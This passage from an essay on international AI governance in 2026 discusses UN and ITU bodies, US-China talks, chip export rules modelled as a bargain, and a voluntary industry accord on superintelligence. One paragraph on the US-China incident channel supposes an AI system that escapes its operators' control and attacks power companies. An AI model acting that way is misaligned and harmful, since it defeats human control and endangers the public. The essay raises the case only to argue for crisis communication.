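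Technical standards offer a similar kind of influence. Stokel-Walker describes how Chinese institutions have organised themselves inside the ITU's standards groups while many Western executives no longer know what the ITU does. At the July summit in Geneva, a Chinese state-backed academy launched an international effort to develop tests for large AI models. ITU standards are voluntary, but a later treaty could ban models that score above some level on a test of dangerous abilities. Whoever wrote the test would then already have decided much of what the treaty covered, and a country with one vote in 193 could have helped write it.

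### Joining more than one club

The closest American counterpart to the Shanghai organisation is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, including Germany, the European Union and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The group therefore gives a place to the states that make chips and chipmaking machines, which have no seat under the two-power draft treaty.

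Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, but its members could do more together than the members of either UN body. If the Dutch and American governments both refused to license sales to a country, that country would have great difficulty building advanced chips. Chatham House calls the group a coalition of capabilities, based on exchanging economic benefits rather than on shared democratic values. Its purpose is to secure supplies and promote growth, and nobody has asked it to limit training runs. But it shows that a state with leverage can find a place in a coalition that has no formula for weighting votes.

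Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. It also has a place on the AI for Good commission and, like every UN member, in the Global Dialogue. None of these bodies requires it to stay out of the others. For a state with little compute, several weak memberships are probably better than one, because each great power then has a reason to offer it something. If either power banned trade with non-members, as the ozone treaty did, Kazakhstan would have to pick a side, and its extra seats would no longer help it much.

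### Washington and Beijing

The governments of the United States and China, which have most of the world's compute, have been talking directly. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments were to hold the next exchange by November.

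In Shenzhen that month, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, and the two sides reportedly agreed to keep humans in military decisions. President Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no known way to verify either promise, and it would be hard to invent one, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or simply approved it. Such a promise is also easy to keep for now, if neither army wants to hand these decisions to a machine.

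An incident channel can be useful without votes or penalties. Suppose an AI system running in a Chinese data centre begins attacking American power companies. A quick message from Beijing that the system had escaped its operators' control could prevent Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. Washington would have to believe the message, which would be more likely if the two governments had already exchanged accurate reports about smaller incidents. Other countries would depend on the goodwill of both governments, because nothing in the announced arrangement would require anyone to warn Malawi if the same system also threatened its hospitals.

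The talks have only two seats and require both sides to agree, which gives each side as much formal power as a realist could ask for. So far neither government has accepted a limit on training, an inspection or a duty to report large data centres. Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for both at present. Its reasons have little to do with votes, and a veto would not remove them. The United States sees no benefit in a treaty that constrains its companies, because it can regulate them itself if it wants to. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods.

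### The November chip rules and China's fallback

On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its new licence requirements for chips and rented computing power. Whatever their purpose, they leave China worse off if the talks end without an agreement. Chinese firms could lose much of the computing power they rent abroad, which makes up 24% to 40% of their total, depending on the estimate.

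The worked bargain shows roughly how this could change the terms. Here bloc A is the United States, bloc B is China alone, the fallbacks start at the same 40 and 10, and a deal is assumed to lift the rules. If China's fallback falls in proportion to the compute it loses, it drops to 7.6 on the lower estimate and to 6 on the higher one. If the rules also cost the United States 1 in lost sales, its share rises from 65 to 65.7 or 66.5. The gain is small because American firms lose customers and renting is only part of China's supply. It would be smaller if Chinese firms found ways around the rules, as they have with smuggled chips.

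China's controls on minerals work the same way in the opposite direction. Suppose the United States would lose 3 from them and China would lose 1 if the talks failed. With both countries' measures in place and the lower estimate for rented compute, the American share is 64.7, slightly less than before either side acted. Something like this exchange took place in 2025. China announced much wider controls on rare earths in October, and within weeks each government suspended some of its measures for a year. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms.

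The rules could also improve China's fallback in the long run. Chinese companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia will buy more from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and practice to improve. That would take years, because Huawei is far behind Nvidia and the same rules keep Chinese designers out of foreign foundries. The sooner a government expected a deal, the more weight it would give to China's immediate loss over Huawei's later improvement.

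Whether the rules count as a threat in the moral sense depends on whether Washington would want them even if no talks were planned. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, long before the two countries had an AI dialogue to influence, which suggests that the rules are ordinary policy. Their timing might suggest a threat, but governments often spend months preparing measures that they then announce before a summit. Outsiders can work out how the rules affect the bargain much more easily than why Washington adopted them.

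The rules also affect countries outside the talks. The new chip licence requirements cover Brazil and Indonesia, which both signed the Shanghai agreement in July. They have seats in an organisation that aims to widen access to AI, but it has no chips to distribute and cannot make Washington issue a licence. China could offer them some of its own chips, though it has few to spare. Their equal place in the Dialogue in Geneva does not help either, because the Dialogue cannot review American export decisions.

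### What companies have signed and where they sit

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The accord takes the same approach as an executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain new models before release and rules out any mandatory licence.

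Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign the accord. Their absence would matter for enforcement because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies like these. An auditor who found that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken its promises could report to that company's board, but would have no say under the accord over the cloud company that could switch off the machines. Foreign governments have no role in the accord, although people in their countries bear some of the risk.

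Executives have also gained places beside heads of state. In June, leaders of the G7 group of large industrial democracies had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies in Évian, France. In July, the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The Chinese company ZTE also has a member, but the American and Chinese governments do not.

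Intelsat let a private company cast the American vote under the president's supervision, while the commission seats American companies without their government. The commission cannot make rules, so these seats are not a step towards giving companies weight of their own. Its priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which does not threaten Amazon's interests, so Amazon does not need a vote to protect them. The commission is modelled on a broadband body founded in 2010, which has advocated access for 15 years while a quarter of the world remains unconnected.

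The stronger complaint, made in an open letter, is that the commission includes no civil society groups or academics. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear about the harm AI does. A company that sells AI in Togo and the president of Togo may both have reasons to play down such harm. Giving states equal seats would not solve this because, as Buchanan and Keohane argued, many governments do not represent their people.

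### Two readings of the same record

A realist would say the year is easy to explain, because states accept equal seats where nothing is at stake, and the two governments that could enforce a limit on AI deal with each other in private. Chatham House supports part of this account, arguing that the UN generally cannot override sovereign states on technology and that the UN's search for consensus tends to produce the weakest text everyone can accept. It expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is worse than coordinating.

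However, the pattern would look much the same if the realist were wrong about seats. Governments gave the Dialogue equal seats and no powers in the same resolution, so nobody has seen how the United States would respond to a body with equal seats and a real but limited power. The US-China talks have not tested the alternative, because neither side has proposed a binding limit there and then kept or broken it. A realist can say that seats matching power are necessary but not sufficient, and the failure of two equal veto holders to agree on a limit is consistent with that. But the talks are then not evidence that better seats for the powerful produce commitments.

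A modest draft treaty would reveal more than another summit. Suppose it required every state to report serious AI accidents within three days and let a two-thirds vote of all members change the rule later. If the United States refused to sign, then signed the same text after receiving a veto over changes, that would be strong evidence for the realist view. If it refused both versions, the duty to report would be the more likely obstacle. The United States and China could run a similar test between themselves by agreeing to announce their largest training runs in advance, since each would eventually have a run it preferred to hide.

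The Dialogue may not last long enough for such a test. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel's members serve until February 2029. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. Each state has one vote in the Assembly on whether to continue it, and the United States cannot veto the decision. The United States could still make the Dialogue harder to run by paying its UN dues late, since they make up 22% of the regular budget.
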